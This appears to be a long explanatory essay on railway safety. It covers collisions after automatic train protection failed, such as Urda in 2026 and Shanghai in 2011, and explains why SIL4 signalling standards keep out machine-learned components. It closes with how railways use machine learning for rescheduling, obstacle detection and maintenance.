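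All 49 deaths occurred at Fort Totten and Wenzhou, where the signalling had false information about an occupied track. Two fatal accidents are too few to show that false information is generally more dangerous than a wrong rule. The accident at Kajigaya could have killed people if the second train had been going faster, and no passengers were on board in the Hong Kong collision. These cases are known because they led to collisions or official inquiries, so they cannot show how often each type of fault occurs.

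The remedies for incomplete rules and false information differ more clearly. Engineers can correct an incomplete rule by adding the missing condition, if they know it is missing. False information requires a second measurement that does not fail together with the first. At Fort Totten, this could have been the train's position a minute earlier. At Shin-Sugita, a sensor on the wheels could have detected that the train was rolling towards the buffer. The Cambrian system could have read the speed limits back from the data it was sending to trains. The signaller's screen showed only the limits that should have been in that data.

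Replacing the spacing rule with a learned policy would not have helped at Fort Totten if the policy received only the present state of the track circuits, because its input would have shown the same empty block. If it also received the earlier positions of trains, it might have learned that a train cannot disappear from the track, but only if its training included track circuits that stopped detecting trains. Engineers could write a rule that checks for disappearing trains in a few lines of code, and could prove that it covered every block.

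Most of these failures also followed a change. Crews had replaced a part at Fort Totten five days before the collision, and railway staff had altered the track at Kajigaya ten years before the failure there. The Singapore and Hong Kong failures occurred while new signalling was being introduced, and the Cambrian computer lost its data in a restart. After a change, years of safe operation are evidence only about the parts that stayed the same. When engineers replace an impedance bond or alter a setting, they can usually identify the unchanged parts and concentrate their tests on the rest. Retraining a neural network can alter its response to any input, even one it handled correctly before, so engineers would have to retest the whole network.

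## Collisions after automatic protection failed and people took over

When automatic protection fails, a railway can hold every train where it is or let people move trains without it. Stopping is the safe state, but passengers cannot stay on stationary trains indefinitely, so railways have degraded modes for moving trains again. How much danger these modes add depends on what has failed.

| What has failed | What still protects the train | What people have to do |
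|---|---|---|
| Automatic driving | Automatic protection and signals | Drive the train and stop it at stations |
| Continuous automatic protection | Lineside signals | Also obey signals and speed limits, with little to correct a mistake |
| Lineside signals as well | Nothing automatic | Also make sure the track ahead is empty |

Staff can check that the track is clear by telephone block, in which the station ahead confirms that the last train has arrived before the next one leaves. Drivers can also drive on sight, slowly enough to stop short of anything they see.

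### Urda

At 8.53 a.m. on 28 October 2026, a high-speed train ran into the back of another at Urda, on the line from Madrid to Seville. The moving train belonged to Renfe, Spain's state operator. The other, run by the private company Iryo, was standing at the signal before Urda station. The two trains were carrying 538 people, and 69 people died. In its early findings, AITAT, Spain's accident investigation authority, estimates that the trains collided at 160 to 200 km/h (Bustos, 2026, *AITAT details Urda accident in first report*).

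The line's automatic protection system, LZB, had failed 22 minutes earlier. LZB continuously supervises each train's speed. Euronews' *Primer informe de Urda* (2026) reports that 63 kilometres of line were without protection. Trains there had to rely on lineside signals, while the control centre in Madrid and the drivers exchanged written messages about how to proceed.

LZB can let one train follow another into the same lineside block, because it gives each train its own limit. A lineside signal protects only the entrance to its block. If LZB fails when two trains are in the same block, no lineside signal separates them, so somebody has to know that both are there and tell the second driver to go slowly.

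This appears to be what went wrong at Urda. *One month since the Urda tragedy* (Bustos, 2026) reports that the two trains had probably stopped in the same block. The rules then required the Renfe train to restart at restricted speed, but the controllers authorised normal running. The Iryo train had been slow to reset its systems and was still standing at the signal.

The impact speed gives a rough idea of how far apart the trains were when the Renfe train set off. If it accelerated from a standstill at an average of 0.3 m/s², it needed 3.3 kilometres to reach 160 km/h, or 5.1 kilometres and about three minutes to reach 200 km/h. The driver therefore probably couldn't see the Iryo train at the start. Stopping from 160 km/h takes about 1,630 metres, compared with about 145 metres from 40 km/h. Covering the 5.1 kilometres at 40 km/h would have taken about eight minutes, which is less than five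 minutes longer.

These causes are provisional, and AITAT's final report may take a year. AITAT describes a chain of faults, instructions and actions that no other safeguard interrupted. It had not interviewed any drivers or controllers when it published its first note. According to elDiario.es's *Qué dice el segundo informe sobre el accidente ferroviario de Urda* (2026), a second document covered the messages in more detail but left every hypothesis open.

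### The driver who objected

Another driver questioned an instruction that morning, warning that running could not be "normal", and the controllers agreed. El Español's *Los investigadores creen que "la cadena de averías, instrucciones y acciones* (2026) links to an account by Óscar Puente, then transport minister, which the newspaper summarised as chaos in the control centre.

In that exchange, at least one driver knew the rule, and the controllers accepted it when reminded. This does not mean the driver of the Renfe train should have objected too. A driver can challenge an instruction that conflicts with a known rule, but the rule for restarting depends on where the other trains are, which the controllers usually know better. AITAT will have to establish what each driver knew.

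The controllers' unions put more weight on working conditions. Bustos (2026), in *Lo inexplicable del accidente de Urda*, argues that the accident may have originated in staff shortages and heavy workloads, which control staff had complained about for years, and in problems known since 2017. One union called strikes for 17 and 19 November, and all the rail unions joined the first. By then Puente had resigned, and the heads of Renfe and of Adif, the company that runs the track and the control centres, had also left their posts.

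After a similar incident, AITAT's predecessor, CIAF, warned in 2024 that the controllers' check was liable to fail and asked for technical safeguards, according to El Español's *La CIAF exigió en 2024 reforzar el sistema y los protocolos* (2026). *La Comisión de Investigación de Accidentes Ferroviarios pide medidas técnicas* (Zahinos González, 2026) reports that the commission also proposed stronger procedures, changes to signals and a radio-based form of ETCS. The railway therefore knew that after a protection failure, only a single human check could prevent a collision, which makes it hard to treat Urda as one controller's unforeseeable mistake.

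### Rule changes since Urda

On 1 November, Renfe ordered its drivers to keep to 40 km/h if LZB fails, according to RTVE's *Renfe envía una consigna obligatoria a sus maquinistas para limitar la velocidad* (2026). The new rule also requires an empty block. El Español's *Renfe refuerza la seguridad en el AVE Madrid-Sevilla con un protocolo* (2026) quotes the opposition People's Party, which called the change five days late and an admission that the old procedure was wrong. The second criticism is only partly fair. The old procedure apparently also required restricted speed in this situation, but it relied on controllers to recognise it. The fixed limit applies even if they have lost track of a train.

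A week later, AITAT recommended that high-speed trains run on sight whenever traffic resumes after a protection failure, until the railway revises its procedures. La Región's *La investigación de Urda pide limitar la velocidad de los trenes* (2026) reports that AITAT also wants a review of control-centre procedures and an assessment of the risks of switching to the backup system.

The delay from such a rule depends on how long it applies. At 40 km/h, a train needs about 95 minutes to cover 63 kilometres, compared with 15 minutes at 250 km/h. But a train may need to go slowly only as far as the next lineside signal, which can confirm that the following block is clear. Slowing trains only on that first stretch would remove most of the danger and add a few minutes to the journey. Keeping the limit until LZB was working again would be safer still, but managers would come under pressure to relax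 it.

The Spanish government approved a wider plan on 3 November. It includes automatic alerts in control centres, an electronic message log, checklists, a safety audit and the completion of ETCS on the Madrid–Seville line, according to Diario Sabemos' *Así es el Plan del Gobierno para reforzar la seguridad del AVE* (2026). Anadolu Ajansı's *İspanya hükümeti, tren kazalarını önlemek için ek güvenlik tedbirleri getirdi* also lists more staff and a temporary cut in the number of trains but not seats. Catalan News' *Spain approves urgent measures to strengthen rail safety* (2026) reports that a decree-law on drivers' working hours and inspections followed.

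Under the plan, a second controller will check orders to drivers, according to La Voz de Asturias' *Puente anuncia que un segundo controlador supervisará las órdenes a los maquinistas* (2026). If one order in 100 is wrong during a failure and the second controller catches nine out of ten wrong orders, the share of orders that are wrong when they reach drivers would fall to one in 1,000. The improvement would be much smaller if both controllers looked at the same misleading display, or if the second approved orders quickly to keep trains moving.

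The electronic log could provide a more independent check if it received train positions from the signalling. The software could then reject an order for normal running until the train had passed its next signal. The plan also includes an AI agent and a digital twin, a computer model of the network that staff can use to simulate failures and spot anomalies. These might help controllers locate trains, but the railway doesn't need machine learning to enforce a speed limit after a restart. ETCS will also fail sometimes, so the line will still need a safe way to restart trains.

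### Shanghai and Kuala Lumpur

On 27 September 2011, a loss of power disabled signalling on Line 10 of the Shanghai metro, and staff switched to telephone block. About 40 minutes later, a train ran into the back of another standing in the tunnel near Yuyuan Garden station. More than 270 people were injured, but nobody died. The city's investigation found that a dispatcher had ordered telephone block without first locating every train in the affected section. A station attendant then accepted the next train without properly checking that the track was empty.

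Telephone block has the same weakness as lineside signalling at Urda. It keeps trains apart once staff have established that each section is empty, but it does not detect a train already inside when the method starts. The driver in Shanghai saw the stationary train on a curve and braked from 54 to 35 km/h. A lower initial speed would have let the driver stop despite the dispatcher's and attendant's mistakes.

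Kuala Lumpur's Kelana Jaya Line normally runs without drivers. On 24 May 2021, a member of staff was manually driving an empty train in a tunnel near KLCC station when it collided head-on with a train carrying 213 passengers. More than 200 people were injured. Malaysia's transport minister later attributed the accident to the driver, who had set off in the wrong direction.

On a line where trains report their own positions, the control system may also have more trouble tracking a train whose onboard equipment has failed. If that train is driven manually, it can endanger others still running automatically. Staff can prevent this by keeping automatic trains out of the whole area until the manual train has left, which protects passengers even if the driver goes the wrong way.

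### Bedford

In June 2026, at Bedford in England, a train that had passed a red signal ran into another train, which had been stopped by a fault in a warning system. This collision does not fit the pattern. Britain's rail investigators published an interim report in October.

At Urda and in Shanghai, people allowed a train to move towards another that they had failed to locate or take into account. At Bedford, the second train passed a red signal. That can happen even when controllers know where every train is, because a driver may miss the signal or brake too late, or the train may slide on slippery rails. Bedford is therefore better evidence about the protection of red signals than about the return to human control. It also shows that a train stopped by a fault still depends on working protection behind it.

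### Washington's 15 years of manual driving

Washington's Metrorail provides a much longer test of manual driving. After the Fort Totten collision in 2009, operators drove the trains by hand until automatic operation returned to the Red Line in December 2024 and to the other lines in 2025.

Metrorail had given up automatic driving but kept automatic protection. It also had time to train its staff and adjust the timetable, and its operators drove every day. The controllers at Urda had none of these advantages, and they had 22 minutes. Years of manual driving without another accident on the scale of Fort Totten suggest that people can drive trains safely for a long time if automatic protection still limits their mistakes.

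Operators driving manually sometimes stopped in the wrong place at a platform or passed a red signal. Overshooting a platform usually causes a delay, although passengers could fall if the operator opened doors beyond the platform's end. Passing a red signal is more dangerous because the train may enter another train's path.

Automatic operation should make station stops more consistent, but a train can still overshoot if the rails are slippery, its brakes are weak or its position data are wrong. Metrorail also expected automatic operation to reduce red-signal overruns, since operators would have fewer chances to misjudge a stop.

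The staged return of automatic operation lets analysts compare automatic and manual lines over the same months. Platform overruns per 10,000 stops are a useful measure, because trains stop so often that a real difference should appear quickly. Red-signal overruns are much rarer. If operators had passed 12 red signals a year across the network, a third of them on the Red Line, then about 1.7 would have been expected there under manual driving during the five months when only that line ran automatically. The chance of none would have been 19%, so the absence of overruns in that period would not establish that automatic operation was safer.

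### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why taking over from a machine is difficult. Designers automate a job partly because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch the machine for faults and take control when it fails.

Bainbridge gave several reasons why operators may do this badly. Manual skills deteriorate without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may have lost much of the skill needed to run it by hand. Operators also recall knowledge less easily when they seldom use it, and they have to try actions to learn which ones work. Yet operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

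Operators also need an up-to-date mental picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that process operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who takes over suddenly has to act before forming that picture. People are also poor at watching for rare events, and their attention to a display where little happens fades within about half an hour.

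Lost driving skill explains little about the collisions at Urda and in Shanghai. The Renfe train at Urda was probably going at a speed its driver believed was authorised, and the driver in Shanghai braked on seeing the other train. Lost skill is a more plausible explanation for the Kuala Lumpur collision, because staff on a driverless line rarely drive. But the driver there may have set off in the wrong direction more because of poor instructions or a confusing location than because of lack of practice.

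An operator's mental picture of the trains' positions is more important. In Shanghai the dispatcher had not located every train, and at Urda the controllers apparently did not act on two trains being in one block. LZB normally kept those trains apart, so the controllers had no reason to track lineside blocks. Once it failed, they had less time to work out the situation than many of the operators Bainbridge described took before an ordinary shift.

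Learned control could make this harder. If a neural network had been choosing the order of trains, controllers taking over would also have to work out its plan, which they could not do by reading its rules. A display of the next planned movements would help if it kept working during the failure.

### Skills, procedures and staffing

Procedures and staffing could instead explain the collisions. The investigators in Shanghai found breaches of the rules for telephone working, and the Spanish unions blame overwork. At Urda, a rule requiring every train to restart slowly would have protected passengers even if the controller had forgotten how lineside signalling worked.

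Workload could also have mattered. If six trains had stopped on the unprotected line and a controller had needed three minutes with each to confirm its position, send an order and check the driver's reply, the work would have taken 18 of the 22 minutes between the failure and the collision. The controller would also have had to handle any calls about delays or technical faults in that time. Having a second controller check each order takes longer still, so it improves safety only if the railway adds staff or accepts more delay.

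These explanations overlap, but they predict different things. If fading skills are the main problem, controllers who have recently practised handling a protection failure should make fewer mistakes than colleagues with the same workload. If staffing is the main problem, mistakes should rise with the number of trains per controller, even among those who practise often. A railway could test both by recording, for every failure, the number of trains, the staff on duty and the date of their last exercise.

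On present evidence, procedures and staffing explain more of what happened at Urda than lost skills do. One driver recognised the correct rule that morning, the controllers accepted the correction, and investigators had warned about the controllers' check two years before. Bainbridge's argument still explains why a rule that looks simple on paper was hard to apply within 22 minutes. Her remedies included regular hands-on control and simulator practice. She warned that nobody can simulate unknown faults, but the loss of LZB is a known fault that controllers can rehearse.

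### The reversions that nobody counts

Investigators examine collisions, but when people take over safely, the only record is usually a few lines in a log. Without a count of safe takeovers, nobody can calculate how often people fail when they take over. US railroads report failures of Positive Train Control, but the number of failures does not show how many trains then ran safely without it.

A rough estimate suggests that the risk is concentrated in periods of degraded working. The Madrid–Seville line opened in 1992. If LZB had failed somewhere on it for an hour every week, the line would have spent about 1,800 hours in degraded working, or 0.8% of roughly 225,000 hours of service. If the danger of a collision caused by a wrong movement order were the same at all times, there would be less than a 1% chance that the collision at Urda would fall in those hours. One accident cannot give a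 reliable rate, and the weekly failure is only an assumption. But failures would have to be far more frequent than once a week for degraded working to look as safe as normal running.

The same assumption implies that staff had handled about 1,800 failures without a comparable disaster. That would be a good record for people working under pressure, but not good enough for trains that carry hundreds of passengers at 200 km/h. The record could also have made the procedure seem safer than it was, because a wrong order does no harm if the train ahead has already left. To find such errors, a railway would have to compare the orders sent in each failure with the trains' actual positions, even when no accident followed.

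## Why the highest rail safety level keeps out learned components

When LZB failed at Urda, controllers and drivers took over the job of a protection system. European railways now generally expect new protection systems to meet safety integrity level 4 (SIL4), the highest of four levels. At SIL4, a function must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. Engineers can meet this level with hand-written rules because the evidence comes largely from how they write and check the program. Training produces the decisive part of a learned component, so much of that evidence is missing, and testing cannot replace it.

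### What a SIL4 claim consists of

A SIL4 claim in Europe rests on three standards. EN 50126 covers safety management throughout a system's life, EN 50129 covers signalling electronics and the safety evidence for them, and EN 50716 covers software. EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in 2023, and countries had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting national standards. The main changes in the new edition of EN 50129, CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), concern tests, development tools and cybersecurity, not AI. The 2018 edition, which the Dutch standards body NEN (2018) also published, can stay in use until May 2029.

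A claim starts with a hazard analysis, in which engineers list what could go wrong, drawing on past experience and working through possible failures. The railway then sets a tolerable hazard rate for each hazard, the highest frequency it will accept. It can set this rate by estimating the risk directly, by comparing it with the performance of existing systems, or by using a qualitative method. Suppose it will accept a train wrongly entering an occupied section once in 200 million hours, or 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. If a single function prevents this, that function must meet the whole rate, which puts it in SIL4.

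The engineers then have to show that the function meets the rate, but they can calculate this only for random failures of electronic components, whose rates they can estimate from experience. Software doesn't wear out. Its faults are mistakes in the specification, design or code, and EN 50129 treats such mistakes as impossible to quantify. Each SIL therefore also comes with a set of methods that should keep these mistakes rare. The evidence for SIL4 software is that its developers used the methods the industry trusts at that level, rather than a measured failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour.

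At SIL3 and SIL4, developers must trace every requirement through the design to the code and the tests, split the program into modules, and define every interface fully. To check a module, they normally run tests, measure how much of the code the tests covered, and either write a formal proof or analyze the code without running it.

An independent assessor then judges whether the developers followed the standards and whether the system is fit for its purpose. The assessor must be separate from the people who design, operate and maintain the system, and may interview staff, watch tests or inspect equipment. The supplier collects the evidence in a safety case, which also lists conditions the railway must follow, such as maintenance rules. The railway accepts the system based on the safety case and the assessor's report. Any later change that could affect safety requires repeating the relevant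 part of this process.

### How the software standard treats AI

EN 50716 rates each technique at each level, from "mandatory" to "not recommended". It rates AI and machine learning "not recommended" from SIL1 to SIL4, and makes no recommendation for or against them at Basic Integrity, the level below SIL1. A developer may still use a technique rated "not recommended" if the developer justifies it in writing and the assessor accepts the justification. The standard gives the same rating to rearranging a system's parts while it runs and to resetting a program to an earlier state after a fault.

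An annex gives four reasons for caution. Training data may leave out situations that occur in service. Testers cannot tell how much of a trained network their tests have covered, because they cannot read its structure as they would read code. A network's main strength is generalising to cases nobody specified, but this makes it hard to check that it learned the right function. The network also relies on correlations, so a tiny change in an image can change what it recognises. According to the annex, solutions may be possible in future, but nobody can yet be confident of finding them.

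A draft amendment from April 2026 keeps the mark and adds no technical requirements. The committee explains in the draft's catalogue entry that standards for verifying AI in safety-critical systems are still at an early stage. Comments closed in June 2026, and the entry gives April 2027 as the publication date.

The draft clarifies that the mark applies to software that runs in service, not to the tools developers use. So a language model could write code for an interlocking if the developers check the code by the usual methods and record which version of the model they used. This may be the easiest way for machine learning to contribute to SIL4 software, because the finished program still consists of rules that people can read and prove correct.

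### Why testing cannot carry the claim

A supplier could try to skip the prescribed methods and simply run the system until its record was convincing. Suppose a function fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of no failure in T hours is then e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, testers need a failure-free run long enough for this chance to fall to 5%, so

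T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

The table applies this to the upper limit of each level, for a fleet of 1,000 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour must be below | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 3 weeks |
| SIL2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 7 months |
| SIL3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 6 years |
| SIL4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 60 years |

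A single failure during the SIL4 test would raise the requirement to about 470 million hours, or 95 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made this argument at NASA for systems such as flight controls. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

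They also examined a possible shortcut, in which developers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one of six experimental programs, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as the developers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

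Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. If testers know nothing about a program beforehand and then see it run for ten years without a failure, a simple Bayesian assumption gives it only about a 50% chance of running for another ten years without one. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites their paper and notes that IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability by testing. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest".

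These arguments apply equally to rule-based software. The difference is that its developers have other evidence to offer.

### What proof leaves out

An interlocking with 100 on-off inputs has about 10³⁰ possible combinations. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. A proof can cover them all, because the rule against giving two trains conflicting routes depends on only a few inputs at a time, and a computer can check that no combination breaks it.

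The proof only shows that the program matches its requirements. If a requirement is wrong or missing, developers can trace every requirement they wrote, prove that the code meets them all and still build a dangerous system. The missing condition at Kajigaya was an error of this kind. EN 50716 states that there is no known way to prove the absence of faults in reasonably complex software, "especially the absence of specification and design faults".

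Proof can remove whole classes of coding error from rule-based software, but people still have to get the requirements right, so such software only partly avoids the testing problem. Engineers can prove little about a neural network that detects people on the track, because nobody can define in logical terms which arrangements of pixels show a person. They can prove narrower properties, for example that a slight change in brightness doesn't alter the network's answer for a given image, but this doesn't establish that the answer was right.

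### A verified monitor around a learned component

Engineers can avoid trusting a network by having a simpler program check its output. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) applies this approach to a locomotive that moves around a yard. A learned system detects obstacles and signs, and a conventional program decides how to drive. A monitor checks each sign that the network reports, which gives strong confidence that the reported signs are real. The monitor cannot catch signs that the network missed, so the designers rely on other measures for those, such as systematic test cases.

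A map can cover some of those misses. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control to Validate AI-Based Train Systems* (2024), a program called a safety shield stores the positions of the signals, and the train stops if the network reports no signal where the map has one. In simulation, between 63% and 100% of runs were safe, depending on the setup. The setup with neither the shield nor the check on reported signals scored 100%, but only because the train always stopped for a stop signal that wasn't there and never reached a real one.

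The reason for the remaining failures matters more than the percentages, because the custom network in that experiment was imperfect. A missed detection could still let a train pass a signal in situations that the shield did not cover. Obstacles are harder to handle, because no map can show where a person or a fallen tree will be. A monitor therefore works best when engineers can state in advance what the right answer must look like. They can do this for conflicting green lights and fixed signals, but not for most obstacles on a railway line.

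### Sensors that fail together

Another approach is to use several detectors and stop the train if any of them finds an obstacle. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (2023) applies this to unattended freight trains. It combines redundant channels with a method for verifying the neural networks, and calculates the risk assuming that the channels fail independently.

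Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same obstacle one time in a million. But if just 1% of the camera's misses occur in fog that also blinds the scanner, those cases add 10 shared misses per million obstacles. The total is then about 11 per million, 11 times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

Under EN 50129, engineers may multiply probabilities in this way only if each function can prevent the hazard alone, works on a different principle and does not depend on the other's output. The system must also detect a fault in either function and enter a safe state in time. Two cameras running the same network would not meet these conditions. A camera and a scanner with different networks might, but they could still share a weakness if both networks learned from recordings that contained no fallen trees.

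Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to separately written programs. Developers of such programs might make similar mistakes, and nobody can test whether the programs fail independently at the very low rates that matter. To confirm a joint miss rate of one in a million, testers would need about three million encounters, the amount of testing that redundancy was supposed to avoid. Different sensors can still make a train much safer, but the safety case should assume some shared failures.

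### Counting encounters instead of hours

Less testing is needed if dangerous situations are rare. Suppose a train meets an obstacle once in 10,000 hours. To keep missed obstacles below 10⁻⁸ per hour, the detector may miss no more than one obstacle in 10,000. By the same formula, showing this takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss, instead of 300 million hours of running. Butler and Finelli allowed for such cases, calculating that a system that received only one input a month could pass in 16 days if each input took a tenth of a second to test.

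The encounters have to be independent and typical of real service. A 10-second video of one person on the track contains 250 frames but only one encounter, and tests with dummies on a sunny track provide little evidence about detecting a child in falling snow. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025) cites DIN DKE SPEC 99004, a German specification published in May 2025 for describing a train's operational design domain, the range of conditions it should be able to handle. An agreed description would help testers choose a representative sample and help an assessor notice what the testers had left out.

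The German project safe.trAIn has worked on a complete safety argument for obstacle detection on a driverless regional train. One of its papers, *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance of ML-based Systems in the Railway Domain* (2023), noted that no safety standard yet described how to develop or assess safety-critical machine learning. The project therefore had to design much of the argument itself.

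*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) shows how such an argument works for one part of that train, a network that marks the track pixels in camera images. Engineers start from known weaknesses of machine learning, such as wrong labels in the training data, artificial images that differ from real ones, and sensitivity to small disturbances. They turn each weakness into goals, derive verifiable requirements, and collect evidence for each requirement. For wrong labels, they might require two people to outline the rails in a random sample of images and agree on 99% of them.

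This restores some of the traceability that EN 50716 demands, but it links each weakness to a test rather than each required function to the code. It also has the same gap as an ordinary specification, because a weakness that nobody lists leads to no requirement. It is still clearly better than quoting a single accuracy figure, since an assessor can challenge each step separately.

The project also aims to keep developing and reassessing its networks in service, but every change restarts the count of failure-free hours. If a railway retrained its network every month, 1,000 trains would run about 417,000 hours with each version, which is enough for SIL1 at best.

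### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's 2024 AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law requires an outside body to assess. AI in main-line trains and signalling can meet this definition, but the Act's detailed requirements on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight do not apply to it directly. Instead, the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes technical rules under the rail interoperability directive.

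Under the 2024 text, this high-risk classification takes effect on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028 at the latest. The date matters little to a supplier seeking to certify a neural network, because the obligations will depend on rail rules that the Commission has to write separately.

The interoperability directive excludes metros, and the Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes safety components for managing road traffic but not rail traffic. The Act's high-risk requirements therefore appear not to cover a learned component on a driverless metro, even though metros have far more experience of unattended trains than main lines do. The component would still need approval under national safety rules, and an assessor would probably apply the same European standards. For now, those standards are a bigger obstacle to learned control on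 railways than the AI Act is.

### Human drivers and the SIL4 target

One argument against requiring SIL4 is that human drivers don't meet it either. Drivers in Britain pass about 300 red signals a year. If trains there run for about 10 million hours a year, that is three overruns per 100,000 hours, or 3,000 times the SIL4 limit. Showing with 95% confidence that a learned driver does better would take about 100,000 hours without an overrun, which 20 trains could complete in a year. A railway that demanded SIL4 instead could spend decades relying on human drivers who make more mistakes than the learned system it rejected.

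Defenders of the barrier can answer that this compares different functions. When a driver passes a red signal, a protection system usually acts as a backup, and that backup is the part that needs SIL4. Drivers also have different weaknesses, so they are less likely to all make the same mistake at once than a thousand trains running the same network, which could all misread the same unusual scene, perhaps on the first morning of heavy snow. An average failure rate from a mild year would not reveal that danger.

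Each argument is right about a different part of the railway. For interlockings and train protection, hand-written rules already work and engineers can prove a great deal about them. A learned replacement would give up that proof for little obvious benefit, so the railway loses almost nothing by excluding it. Detecting obstacles on an open line is different, because hand-written rules cope badly with camera images and the present alternative is a person watching the track. If learned systems would do that job better, excluding them makes obstacle detection worse than it could be.

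A lower integrity level could make room for a learned component without weakening the protection system, since EN 50129 allows a railway to derive a tolerable hazard rate from the performance of existing systems. But the "not recommended" mark still applies at SIL1, so the target would have to be laxer than 10⁻⁵ per hour to avoid it. A target based on how often drivers pass red signals would be lax enough, but an assessor might reasonably reject it for a machine that could repeat one mistake across a whole fleet.

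To set a fair target for obstacle detection, a railway would have to know how often its drivers miss obstacles they could have seen in time. These misses are harder to count than signal overruns, because if a driver fails to notice a person who then steps clear of the track, the train's recorder doesn't register it. A railway could measure the rate by putting cameras on trains with human drivers, and could then test a learned detector on the same recordings.

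## Machine learning in rail rescheduling, obstacle detection and maintenance

Railways already use machine learning, but mostly for jobs outside the protection system. A model may suggest which of two late trains should go first, detect people on the track or warn that a set of points is about to fail. The danger of a mistake depends largely on who or what acts on the output. An advisory system makes suggestions to a person. An automatic dispatching system would set the order of trains itself, and a driving system moves and brakes the train.

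Most of the uses in the table are at Deutsche Bahn, the German state railway. *Potenzial von KI im Bahnbetrieb* (Richta, 2025) describes them. Richta heads operations algorithms at DB InfraGO, the company's track subsidiary, so this is an insider's account. S-Bahn is the German name for urban rail networks, and lidar is a laser scanner that measures distance.

| Use | What the model takes in | What it puts out | Who or what acts on it | Latest known status |
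|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescheduling S-Bahn trains | The state of the service | Suggested actions | The train operator's dispatcher | In use in Stuttgart and Munich |
| Speeding up a rescheduling optimiser | Timetable, track and train data | Hints for the search | The optimiser, whose plan staff then check | Pilots |
| Forecasting arrivals | Past and live train data | Expected times | Passengers and staff | Regular service |
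| Detecting obstacles | Camera, lidar or radar data | Objects and their distances | Software that warns or brakes | Trials |
| Monitoring points | Current drawn by the motor | Warning of a failure | Maintenance staff | Regular service |
| Finding graffiti | Photographs of trains | A work order | Cleaning staff | In use in Hamburg |

Deutsche Bahn shows passengers delay forecasts in its app and plans to improve them with more AI, according to ntv's *Deutsche Bahn will Verspätungsprognosen mit KI verbessern* (2026). The forecasts do not control train movements, though a bad one can make a passenger miss a connection.

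### Which train goes first

Rescheduling means changing the order, timing or route of trains after a delay. The simplest case is two trains that need the same single track in opposite directions. Suppose a train takes 10 minutes to cover the track, and the next can enter 2 minutes after it leaves. Train A is due to enter from the west at 10.00 and train B from the east at 10.12, but A is x minutes late.

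If train A is x minutes late and goes first, train B also enters x minutes late, and the total delay is 2x. If B goes first, it is on time, but A waits until 10.24 and the total is 24 minutes. The dispatcher should therefore keep the planned order if A is less than 12 minutes late and swap the trains if it is later than that. Somebody has to choose how to weight the delays, even if a computer decides the order. If the railway counts each passenger's delay and B carries three times as many passengers as A, the totals become 4x and 24, and the dispatcher should swap the trains once A is more than 6 minutes late.

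The best order for two trains can change when other trains are taken into account. With A 13 minutes late, swapping the order cuts the total delay from 26 minutes to 24. But A then enters 11 minutes later than it could have, and a third train waiting for it at the next passing loop might lose all 11. For this reason, Richta (2023), in *Automatische Dispositionsassistenz auf Grundlage Produktionsmodell Betrieb ADA-PMB für mehr Pünktlichkeit*, argues for optimising all the trains in an area together instead of settling conflicts two trains at a time. This is difficult because 20 such conflicts allow about a million combinations.

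### Search against learning in Flatland

Swiss Federal Railways and the competition platform AIcrowd developed a simplified simulator for this problem, which Mohanty, Nygren and colleagues (2020) describe in *Flatland-RL*. In Flatland, trains move over a grid and sometimes break down at random. A program has to get them to their destinations in time without a deadlock, in which trains block one another permanently.

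The program that won the first contest, in 2019 and 2020, searched a time-expanded graph, a network in which each point represents one place at one time. After a breakdown, it tried to keep the trains entering each cell in their earlier order, which helps to avoid deadlocks. On average, 99% of trains arrived in time, according to *Winning Solution of the AIcrowd SBB Flatland Challenge 2019-2020* (Andreica, 2021).

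A search method won the next contest too. *Flatland Competition 2020* (2021) reports that the winner scored 297.5 points, with 98.6% of trains arriving. The best learned entry scored 214.2 points, with 78.5% arriving, so about 15 times as many trains failed to arrive. Mohanty and colleagues report that the Swiss railway had adapted the best methods from the first contest to its internal models, and that Deutsche Bahn had built prototypes.

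A learned method has since beaten the 2020 winner's planner, but under conditions the planner was not designed for. In *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations*, Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to decide when each train may enter the network and another to choose its route and stops. With 80 trains, about half reached their destinations and no more than 5% ended in deadlock. Many of the others never set off. All the trains ran at the same speed, which put about 64 in operation at once, compared with about 46 under the mixed speeds of the original contest. In the easiest tests, with 7 and 10 trains, the older planner still had the highest share of arrivals. Castagna and colleagues leave mixed speeds to future work, so their finding does not overturn the 2020 result.

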